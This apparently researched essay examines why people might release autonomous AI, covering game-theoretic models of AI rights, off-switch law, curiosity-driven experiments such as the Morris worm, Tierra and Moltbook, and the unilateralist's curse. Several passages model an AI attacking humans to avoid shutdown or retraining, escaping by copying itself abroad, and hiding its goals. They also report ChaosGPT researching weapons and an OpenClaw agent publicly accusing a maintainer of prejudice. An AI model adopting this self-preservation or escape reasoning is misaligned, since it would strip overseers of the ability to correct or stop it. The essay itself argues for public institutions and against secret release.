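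They are concerned with AIs that have goals people don't share, can predict how people will react, and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of defeating humanity but can't do it cheaply. In the 2024 preprint of the article, Salib and Goldstein start with a game in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to stop the other side for good, so it counts as an attack when humans shut an AI down or retrain it. The AI's payoff comes first in each box:

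| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking either way, and so do the humans, by the same reasoning. They end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

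The obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein model a law that does this but still lets people make AIs work for them. Under this law, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and the people exploiting it get 3,500 instead of 5,000. Fighting would get the AI only 1,000, and ignoring the AI would get people only 3,000. Neither side has a reason to change course, so they don't fight.

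Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile. Every protection for the AI requires people to give something up, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep their promise. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to defeat it while they can.

Whether the law can keep the peace also depends heavily on the payoffs. Let *T* be what one side gets by attacking when the other doesn't fight back, and let *x* be what the law makes people give the AI. The AI obeys only if *x* is more than 1,000. People prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if *T* − *x* is more than 3,000. Both can be true only if *T* is more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that when *T* is 3,999, the two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but no law of this kind can resolve it.

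One argument relies on trade between humans and AIs. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain because each would value what it got more than what it gave. A treaty never to attack each other would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But an ordinary court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then further contracts like it.

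In the example, each deal earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000 but ends the trading for good. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so attacking would have been a mistake.

This doesn't guarantee peace, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, so that the AIs have some reason to believe people mean to cooperate.

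Their arithmetic also leaves out the chance that trade will end for some other reason. They say that valuing later deals less than earlier ones would generally mean that more deals are needed, but this is true only if trade is very likely to continue. If each deal has a probability *d* of being the last, the expected total from trading is 3 ÷ *d*. When *d* is 0.1%, that is only 3,000, so attacking looks better however many deals are possible. With these payoffs, trading is better only if *d* is below 0.06%. More valuable deals raise this limit, to 0.6% at 30 per deal. But an AI that expects its makers to replace it next year might not care much about later deals.

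Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who could do her own tax return in half an hour but pays an accountant $300 instead, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI could likewise be better than people at everything and still hire them to look after its servers, so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. Salib and Goldstein admit that if it is short of energy, it would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve.

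Some evidence suggests that trade keeps the peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traditionally traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AI, which doesn't need food and can copy itself.

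### Why this doesn't support a secret release

Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AIs every right people have. They think giving AIs rights to improve their own abilities, reproduce or keep their affairs private would make people less safe. They suggest that the law could require AIs to record how they use computing power, share copies of their weights with regulators and stay out of the weapons business. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

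Salib and Goldstein's proposal would still give AIs a lot of freedom. They could choose their work, keep what they earned and pursue their own goals, and nobody could shut them down on a whim. But courts could fine them or ban them from trading, and Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with something to lose is easier to deter.

All of this requires public institutions. An engineer who secretly lets an AI out of a laboratory can't give it a legally recognised bank account or a court that will hear its case. The AI would have to expect people to hunt it down, so it would be back in the original game, and in a better position to attack. Anybody persuaded by Salib and Goldstein should therefore lobby a legislature.

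Barnett also wants to change the law. He expects that the first AIs with independent goals will be too weak to take over the world, so they will try to escape or persuade people to free them. He argues that if people punish every sign of an independent goal, AIs will learn to hide their goals, but that an AI with a legal way to pursue its goals could safely be open about them. He would still keep some controls on AIs and doesn't think they should get every right they ask for.

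One of the first comments on Barnett's essay compares granting AIs freedom to giving burglars our money so that they needn't sneak around at night. Whatever the law allows, an AI that wants something it forbids still has a reason to cheat. Barnett replies that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk deactivation. The commenter answers that because an AI wouldn't catch the disease, it might get even more paperclips by both owning property and secretly starting a pandemic.

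Barnett seems right about AIs that the police can catch and stop, and the commenter seems right about AIs that they can't. If so, giving an AI freedom is safe only while people can still revoke that freedom, and releasing one with no way to stop it is unsafe from the start.

### Switching off a legal person

Some people oppose AI rights because they think rights would make it illegal to stop a dangerous AI. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, a post updated in January 2026, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio telling the *Guardian* that granting rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have raised similar worries.

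Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even an AI with the full rights of a person could have an off-switch. They distinguish a corporate person, which the state creates and can dissolve, from a natural person, whose fundamental rights the state must recognise. If an AI were only a corporate person, the off-switch would pose no legal problem. If it were a natural person, it would plausibly have a right to go on existing, which could conflict with the human right to protection from catastrophe.

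Courts already deal with conflicts of this kind by letting governments quarantine people who may be infectious, detain suspects before trial and commit some people to hospital against their will. Alexander and Simon argue that US law could treat an off-switch the same way, as long as someone saved the AI's weights and current state and reviewed the decision. A kill switch that permanently destroyed the AI would be much harder to justify.

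People who defend pausing an AI may be underestimating how much it would lose during a long pause. If doctors kept a prisoner asleep for 40 years, he would lose a great deal even if he woke up no older, because his friends and his work would have gone on without him. But that is a reason to review pauses regularly, and people would still keep the ability to pause the AI. An AI that has already copied itself abroad is a harder problem, because no court order will pause the copies.

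*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly concludes that recognizing an AI as a legal person wouldn't give it a right to "roam free". Humans who are dangerous enough don't have that right either.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract under which an AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. This ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that AIs would have a reason to uphold the contract because it would also protect them from each other.

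If the law let only the AI decide what is done to its weights, nobody could lawfully retrain it without its consent. That comes close to full freedom, although the law could still allow a temporary pause, just as it lets police detain people but doesn't let surgeons operate on them without consent. This is still a proposal for a public agreement, which one person with access to a server can't make for everybody.

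### Uncertainty about consciousness

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious. Under some theories, consciousness depends on how information moves between parts of a mind, which a computer might imitate. Under others, it requires a living brain, and some philosophers think consciousness is an illusion. Caviola cites a survey of philosophers in which 39% thought that future AI systems could be conscious and 27% found this implausible.

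In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. In October 2026 Alexander and Simon still judged that language models don't meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, which are usually sentience and the ability to govern oneself.

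Salib and Goldstein point out that protecting AIs that feel nothing wastes some money, while refusing to protect AIs that do feel could result in a moral catastrophe. This is a good argument for cheap protections even when consciousness is unlikely.

However, the balance changes when deciding whether to release an AI, because release may be permanent, like giving up a veto. People who wait can still free the AI if they learn that it is conscious and wants to leave.

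If the AI is suffering, waiting prolongs that suffering, and with millions of copies running the total could be enormous. But somebody who believes this can ask the company to stop running the model. A model saved on a disk presumably feels nothing, so a pause would end the suffering without releasing the AI. The case for release therefore has to rest on some other benefit the AI would get from being free, and that is even harder to establish than its suffering.

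Granting AIs legal rights could also be hard to reverse. Salib and Goldstein accept that once AIs are part of everyday life as independent agents, people might find it very difficult to agree to withdraw those rights. They reply that people would probably unite against AIs after a failed takeover or some other frightening event. They may be right, but only if the event comes early enough for people to do something about it.

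### Copies, votes and choosing to be replaced

AIs could reproduce much faster than people, which creates a problem for democracy. If an AI that could vote copied itself once a day, and so did every copy, there would be 268 million of them after 28 days, enough to outvote 200 million human voters. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that ordinary ideas about reproductive freedom might not work for beings that can copy themselves this quickly.

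One answer is to let AIs trade but not vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that noncitizen immigrants and foreign companies already have secure contracts in the United States but can't vote in federal elections. AIs that owned half the economy might not accept this forever. A law against copying would have little effect on an AI that had escaped the law's reach.

Caviola describes how people might give up their position without anyone attacking them. In this scenario, companies sell AI companions that listen well and share their users' interests, and many users become deeply attached to them. Some users don't want a friend who is only pretending, so companies build companions with real, human-like wishes, including a wish to be free. The companions ask for rights, and their users support them. Once free, the companions compete with people for work, and if they get the vote, they may soon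 outnumber human voters.

Shiller pointed out that artificial beings could get more well-being out of the same resources than humans do. Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries". Even AIs that cared about well-being as much as the kindest humans do could conclude that these beings should get most of the resources. If people agreed, they could end up choosing their own replacement.

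Holders of the successor view want AI to take over. The people in Caviola's story might hate that idea but still support each step toward it because the step seems fair to an AI they know. Arguing against the successor view wouldn't change their minds.

Caviola doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. Companies stand to gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers and would lose that money if the workers owned themselves, so he expects strong resistance and possibly serious conflict. He doesn't think any choice is obviously safe, because he is just as worried about the opposite mistake. People could keep billions or trillions of sentient AIs as property and cause more suffering than in all of history.

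### What believers have done so far

The best-known person to act on behalf of an AI is Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer. While testing a chatbot system called LaMDA, he became convinced it was sentient. He gave documents to a US senator's office, published his conversations with LaMDA and invited a lawyer to his home to talk to it. Google put him on leave in June 2022, said his claims were unfounded, and fired him the next month.

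Lemoine's case shows that a capable insider will risk his job for an AI, even one much weaker than today's systems. But he went to a lawyer, a politician and the press, and there is no sign that he tried to free LaMDA. The demands he attributed to LaMDA were fairly modest: Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and treat it as an employee instead of as property.

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) campaigns against deleting AIs and against their "forced obedience", which goes beyond asking people to treat AIs kindly. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it with a ChatGPT persona called Maya. It had three human and seven AI members when the *Guardian* reported on it in August 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

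The Sentience Institute, a US research group, surveyed about 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and about one in five believed that some AI was already sentient. Caviola reports that 24% thought AI could never be sentient, 38% thought it could be, and the rest weren't sure.

We can't tell from these answers how many people would free an AI. Somebody who supports "legal rights" may only want a law against cruelty. And 69% of respondents in 2023 also supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In another survey, from 2022, people were more willing to give robots basic rights, such as access to energy, than civil rights, such as voting and owning property. To measure the motive for release, researchers would have to ask people whether they would free a sentient AI if its owners refused to.

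Chatbots themselves may prompt some of the campaigning. In September 2025 Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, collected online posts by people whose chatbots had claimed to be conscious and encouraged them to spread the word or argue for AI rights. Her collection shows that this happens, but not how often. It is poor evidence that the chatbots want freedom, because they learn from human writing, which is full of stories about robots who want to be free, and they tend to go along with their users. But a user who believes the chatbot could feel just as strong a duty to help it even if it isn't conscious.

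Several American states have moved in the other direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would stop AI systems from owning property or marrying. It would also declare them "nonsentient", though whether they can feel doesn't depend on the law.

Laws like these would also rule out the contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein hope would keep the peace. Lemoine thought it was worth calling a lawyer, but someone who believes that AIs are suffering an injustice and sees that the law forbids any remedy might become more willing to break the law.

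## Curiosity and the wish to see what happens

Someone who frees an AI out of curiosity only has to think that the result will be interesting. The other three motives depend on a belief that release would do some good, because the AI suffers or would make a good ruler or a worthy heir.

People motivated by curiosity are hard to dissuade with warnings that an AI will turn out badly. If Goertzel became convinced that his AI nanny would govern badly, he would lose his reason for building it, but a curious person might still want to see how it went wrong.

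Uncertainty can even add to the attraction. Suppose a release can end well or badly, and let *p* be the probability that it ends badly. In information theory, the amount a person expects to learn from seeing the outcome, measured in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

If releasing an autonomous AI can end only well or badly, seeing the outcome provides an average of about 0.08 bits of information when the chance of a bad ending is 1%, and a maximum of 1 bit when it is 50%. Someone who cared only about finding out what happens would therefore prefer the 50% risk to the 1% risk. Hardly anyone is that single-minded, but a warning that nobody knows what an AI will do could still tempt some people to try it.

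### Building an AI and letting it go

A person can be curious about whether they can build something, or about what it will do once it is free. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave the classic description of the first kind of curiosity at his 1954 security clearance hearing. He said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

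In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, tells Nick Bostrom that he expects political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asks why, then, he is doing the research, Hinton replies that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth is that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

So a person can work on something they expect to turn out badly. But Hinton also thought AI wouldn't arrive before 2070, which made the danger easier to live with. And he wanted to make a discovery, which doesn't require releasing an autonomous AI. In 2023 he left Google so he could speak openly about the dangers of AI.

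Oppenheimer's team learned that their atomic bomb worked by testing it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, before anyone dropped one on a city. An AI laboratory could likewise learn a lot about whether it had built an AGI by testing it in confinement. It would have to give up control of the AI only if it wanted to know what the AI would do without human control.

A builder who wants to make an AI that can survive without people has to stop looking after it to find out whether they have succeeded.

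### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without attaching itself to other software. Morris's worm ran without anyone's approval and he couldn't call it back, though it wasn't an AI.

Accounts of why Morris released the worm differ. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal ruling on his appeal, says he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security on computer networks was. Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* says he wanted to gauge the size of the internet. A friend quoted in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* just calls him "a curious guy".

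Cornell appointed a commission to investigate, but on his lawyer's advice Morris declined to talk to it. The commission could only speculate about his reasons (The Harvard Crimson, *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*). One possibility it raised was the "unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker completely absorbed with his creation" (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*).

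The design of Morris's worm fits curiosity as a motive at least as well as it fits a wish to demonstrate something publicly. Morris wrote the worm to avoid attention and launched it from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He was unlikely to become famous that way, and he had no obvious way to make money from it. A worm that nobody noticed also wouldn't have demonstrated anything, unless he meant to reveal it later.

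Morris tried to limit the worm. He meant it to use very little computing time, and shutting a computer down removed it. The worm also checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

Morris had badly underestimated the number of such queries. At one a day, a computer would gain about two extra copies in two weeks, and people typically shut computers down every week or two, which would clear the copies out. At one a minute, it would gain more than eight extra copies an hour. Each copy would also send out queries, so the copies would multiply faster as their number grew.

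Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

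Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, but GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says only that it "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with the number by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

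The worm did act independently, although it could do little except spread. The limits Morris set on it depended on a guess about how it would behave on a real network, and he could not correct that guess after releasing it.

### Tom Ray's reserve for digital organisms

About a year later the biologist Thomas Ray had an idea that could have gone wrong in much the same way, but he asked for advice first. He wanted to fill a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves imperfectly, so that they would evolve by natural selection.

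Curiosity seems clearly to have motivated Ray. According to *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992), he neglected a grant-funded project on tropical ecology, and people at his university laughed at him, but the idea kept him awake at night.

He first planned to run the programs directly on an isolated personal computer, with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Levy points out that somebody could still have moved them to another machine through negligence or sabotage. Natural selection would then have favoured whichever programs were hardest to get rid of.

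Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos, suggested that Ray simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one. He could write his programs in a language that worked only on the imaginary computer, so they would be useless anywhere else.

This restriction also made the experiment work better. A random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it, but Ray could design the imaginary computer's language to tolerate mutations. He called the system Tierra and expected to spend years getting anything to evolve. On its first run, in January 1990, he put in a single 80-instruction program. It soon had descendants of only 45 instructions, which were too short to copy themselves and lived as parasites by using the copying code of longer programs. Some of the longer programs then evolved immunity, so Ray got to see surprising evolution without releasing anything.

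Ray next wanted to give his programs a larger environment. In the *Wired* article *Revolution in A-Life Evolution*, Slack (1994) reported that Ray planned to "inoculate" a network of volunteers' computers with the programs and then step back and watch. Ray wanted to know how evolution produces huge increases in complexity, and he also wanted new software.

In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) imagined companies catching promising programs in the reserve, breeding them, neutering them so they couldn't multiply, and selling them. He thought their most obvious use would be as autonomous agents on the internet. Companies could have profited from the plan, but anybody could have collected the programs, and Ray warned that nobody knew how long useful ones would take to evolve.

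He planned several barriers:

- The programs could run only on Tierra's imaginary computers. On a real computer they were just data.
- Tierra itself, which didn't evolve, would carry all the messages between computers and limit how much each program could send.
- Only people who chose to install Tierra would have the programs on their computers. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, if a program tried to move to any other address, Tierra would substitute the closest address of a participating computer.
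- Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

Ray compared Tierra to an email program, which he said safely passes on messages from uncontrollable and sometimes malicious humans because the messages are only data. This was a poor example, because the Morris worm had spread partly through a bug in an email program. Ray's barriers were much better than Morris's, but they still relied on Tierra having no bug that an evolving program could exploit by chance.

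Ray ran the first three tests between November 1996 and January 1997, on about 140 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. Each test lasted a few days, and there is no sign that anything escaped. The programs started with two kinds of "cell", one for copying and one for sensing conditions on other computers, but they lost the sensing cells in every test. Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* an increase from two kinds of cell to three. He admitted that there was no evidence yet on whether digital evolution could come close to natural evolution.

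The programs evolved without anyone directing them, but their human hosts could switch Tierra off at any time. Ray did hope that a successful reserve would become a permanent part of the internet, which might have made it harder to switch off.

### ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal

By 2023, people could run an autonomous program and watch what it did without building the AI themselves. ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, used Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model plan and carry out a series of steps. ChaosGPT's anonymous developer ran it in a mode that didn't ask for approval of each step. It researched weapons, posted tweets, and tried to enlist another AI agent, which refused to help. Twitter later suspended its account.

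The developer posted a video of the agent at work, so the motive seems at least as likely to have been publicity or a joke as curiosity. The agent chose its own steps, but its developer could stop it by closing the program. The main limit on the harm it could do was that it wasn't very capable.

Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, trained a language model called Truth Terminal partly on long conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude. In 2024 he gave it an account on X, where it posted jokes, pleas for money and pieces of an obscene invented religion. He presented the project as both art and research into how ideas spread.

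In July that year Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger launched a cryptocurrency named after the religion, and the bot promoted it. Within weeks the coins were together worth more than $1 billion on paper.

The AI did little of this on its own. Ayrey vetted the bot's posts, at least early on, and he controlled its money. Andreessen chose to send the bitcoin, a stranger made the coin, and speculators drove up the price. But an AI that can only write can have large effects if enough people enjoy acting on what it writes. The project seems to have begun out of curiosity. After the price rose, everyone who held the coin also had a financial reason to keep the bot posting.

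### OpenClaw, Moltbook and Automaton

In early 2026 many more people started running their own agents. One popular program was OpenClaw, which is free and lets a language model read email, edit files and send messages on its owner's computer while the owner is away. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project, under a different name. Most users probably wanted help with their chores, so its popularity is weak evidence of curiosity. Owners decide how much the agent may do, and some set very few limits.

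One owner said they ran an AI agent as a social experiment, to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the graph-drawing software Matplotlib, rejected code from the agent, which ran on OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. When the owner later came forward anonymously to explain the experiment, they denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. If that is true, the agent acted largely on its own, but the only evidence is the owner's account.

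Moltbook is closer to Ray's plan to step back and watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, while humans looked on. Agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness and start a religion. Within days, the site had about 1.5 million agents by its own count.

The security company Wiz then discovered that outsiders could access the site's database. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, with an average of roughly 88 agents each, and the site could not reliably check whether a post came from an AI or a person. Some of the most alarming posts may have been jokes or advertisements by humans, so it is very hard to know how much of the autonomy was real. Many visitors were surely curious. Schlicht got enormous publicity, and Meta bought the site in March.

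In February 2026, the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced Automaton, a project to build AI agents meant to run without a human operator. Each agent has a digital wallet, must pay for its own computing, and stops when the money runs out. It can also change its own code and pay for copies of itself. Wen gave the agents written rules against harming or deceiving people.

This resembles Ray's reserve, except that money takes the place of computing time and no imaginary computer contains the programs. If automatons multiplied and varied, selection would favour those best at earning money and staying switched on, whether or not they followed Wen's rules.

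In practice the automatons weren't very independent. A person had to provide the starting money, and they relied on language models from companies that could cut them off. There is little public evidence that any automaton supported itself for long. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised this dependence and objected to putting more distance between AIs and human feedback. Wen was building a business that sold computing services to AI agents, so he had commercial reasons to launch Automaton even if he was also curious.

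### Do small experiments make people safer?

People who run these experiments can argue that society has to learn how autonomous programs go wrong, and that it is better to learn this from weak ones. The Morris worm is probably their best example. GAO found that the worm apparently did no permanent damage, but that with a few changes it could have caused widespread damage and exposed private information. Agencies set up emergency response centres for computer attacks after the worm, and without it they might have waited until someone malicious released something worse.

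The Cornell commission rejected this defence of Morris. It called the increase in public awareness an accidental by-product, and noted that society doesn't condone burglary because it makes people think about security. That is a good argument against giving Morris credit, but it doesn't settle whether the worm did more good than harm, since even a burglary can lead neighbours to buy better locks.

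The commission also pointed out that computer scientists already knew the operating system had many security flaws. The worm mainly added alarm, which doesn't last. The Code Red worm in 2001 and the Slammer worm in 2003 both spread through flaws for which a fix was already available.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from an experiment, or learn little from it. Someone who watched ChaosGPT fail might conclude that an agent with a terrible goal is harmless, when the failure showed only that this agent wasn't capable enough. Researchers might have learned from Moltbook how agents behave together, but they can't learn much about that from posts that humans may have written.

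These experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part. Ray asked for volunteers, but Morris used other people's computers, and Shambaugh became a subject in someone else's social experiment.

An experiment that looks safe on its own can also be dangerous when many people run similar ones. Suppose each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Each experimenter could reasonably think their own release will almost certainly be fine. But across 1,000 independent releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

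The defence also gets weaker as AI improves. It works only if the AI is too weak to do much harm or if people can reliably stop it. Someone who releases a highly capable AI to find out what it will do can't be sure of either.

Tierra showed that people can learn a great deal from a contained experiment. A defender of releasing autonomous AI could reply that some effects appear only in public, because a contained experiment can't show how the public will react. Truth Terminal is a fair example, since few people would have predicted that a bot that posted obscene jokes could help create a billion-dollar cryptocurrency. But Ayrey kept control of the bot's money and vetted its early posts, so even this experiment didn't require him to release a fully autonomous AI.

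## How these motives differ from competitive pressure

Sigil Wen may have launched Automaton both out of curiosity and to promote a business. When someone has several possible reasons for letting an AI act on its own, it helps to ask whether they would still do it if they had no rival who would gain at their expense by releasing an AI first.

### Taking the rival away

A trading firm lets a program trade without human approval because other firms' programs would otherwise get the good prices first. Without rivals, the firm could wait for a human to check each trade, though it might still remove the human to save on wages. Sotala lists "economic benefit or competitive pressure" as a single reason for release, but only competitive pressure depends on having rivals. A developer with no rivals could still be motivated by greed.

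*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios about AI risk, includes one in which a defence minister's laboratories are already flying drones that can find and kill without human confirmation. The minister is negotiating limits with the country's main rival. If both countries accept limits they can verify, they keep rough parity. If only one goes ahead, it gains a decisive advantage, and if both do, they spend heavily on a dangerous arms race. Without the rival, the minister would have nobody to fall behind and much less use for the drones.

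Some people want AI to rule because human governments are biased, self-interested and short-sighted. A single world government with no competitors could have the same faults, so they would want AI to rule just as much. Goertzel's case is less obvious, because his AI nanny is meant partly to protect people from small groups with dangerous technology. But those groups threaten everyone, and Goertzel isn't competing with them, so his reason doesn't depend on competition either. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a conscious AI captive would have just as much reason to free it if only one laboratory in the world had an AI.

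*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competitive pressure by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that both countries have a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, so each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other climbs to 15, the paused country's security falls to −5. With no rival, it could pause and its security would stay at 10. The formula has no term for how well the AI fares or how wisely anyone governs, so it can't describe people who would release an AI for its own good or for the sake of wiser government.

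### A game between two firms

Suppose firms A and B each have an AI they could release. In this hypothetical game, A's payoff comes first in each box:

| | B restrains | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by releasing its AI, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AIs.

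Now suppose a regulator makes any firm that releases its AI pay a penalty of 1.5. If B restrains, A gets 1.5 by releasing and 2 by restraining. If B releases, A gets −0.5 by releasing and 0 by restraining. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

But suppose A's founder thinks AIs ought to be free, and values the release itself at 4. If B restrains, she gets 3 + 4 − 1.5 = 5.5 by releasing the AI and 2 by restraining. If B releases, she gets 3.5 by releasing and 0 by restraining. The penalty would have to be above 5 to stop her. The penalty of 1.5 still stops B, which gets 0 because it obeyed the rule and A didn't. If the regulator dropped the penalty to help B, B would release its AI too, and the race that the penalty had ended would restart.

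A penalty also has to be larger if some releases go uncaught. If the regulator catches half of all releases, the fine has to be above 2 to deter an ordinary firm and above 10 to deter the founder.

The figure of 4 is arbitrary. If she valued the release at only 0.4, the original penalty would still deter her. The game shows why a penalty that deters firms can fail to deter someone with a strong belief, but it can't be used to estimate how many people have beliefs that strong.

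Real people don't respond to penalties as neatly as the firms do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

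Fernández Domingos and Han expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. They also expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices, and it didn't. The other player did seem to matter. People were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent had, and when they were falling behind. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis of 338 people's choices, so they need confirming.

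Every player in this experiment had an opponent, so the results can't show how many would have chosen Unsafe without one. A version in which some people played alone would come much closer to separating the effect of competition from the desire to go fast.

### The unilateralist's curse

In a race, people can do something that all of them think is harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a harmful release can also happen when nobody is racing and everybody means well. If any one of several people can act alone, the one who is most optimistic about the act decides for everybody. The name comes from the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much because he overestimated the item's value.

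One example is the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Probably only four governments knew the secret, and all four had decided to keep it. The staff, who weren't racing anyone to build a bomb, thought secrecy let a small elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build hydrogen bombs.

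The model behind the curse is simple. Suppose releasing an AI would have a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each person who could release it makes an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is above zero releases the AI. One person makes this mistake with a probability of about 16%. If *N* people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

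1 − 0.84ᴺ.

That is 58% for five people and 97% for twenty. Nobody in the example is reckless, and on average their estimates are exactly right.

The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that people's information is unlikely to be independent in practice. The staff of an AI laboratory read the same test results, and probably many of the same essays. If twenty of them made exactly the same error, they would act like one person and the chance would fall back to 16%. The real figure for such a group could be almost anywhere between 16% and 97%.

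A shared bias is a separate problem. If people overrated release by 1 on average, each would have a 50% chance of favouring it, so even a single person would be dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that people share what they know and discuss it before anyone acts. They also suggest that people act only on a higher estimate of the value of release, because someone who is alone in favouring it has probably overestimated that value. If four people expect such acts to be good about as often as bad, they do best to act only when their estimate is above 1. In the example, this would cut the chance that one of the four releases the AI from about 50% to 9%.

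The other remedy is to let the group decide, through a law or a vote. With a majority vote among five people, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to about 3%. Even letting the tallest person decide would lower it to 16%. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following February.

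Someone who plans to free an AI in secret can't hold a vote without revealing the plan, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position imagine one. An imagined vote would only restrain someone who respects the voters' judgment. A person who thinks most people are prejudiced against AIs would expect to lose the vote and free the AI anyway.

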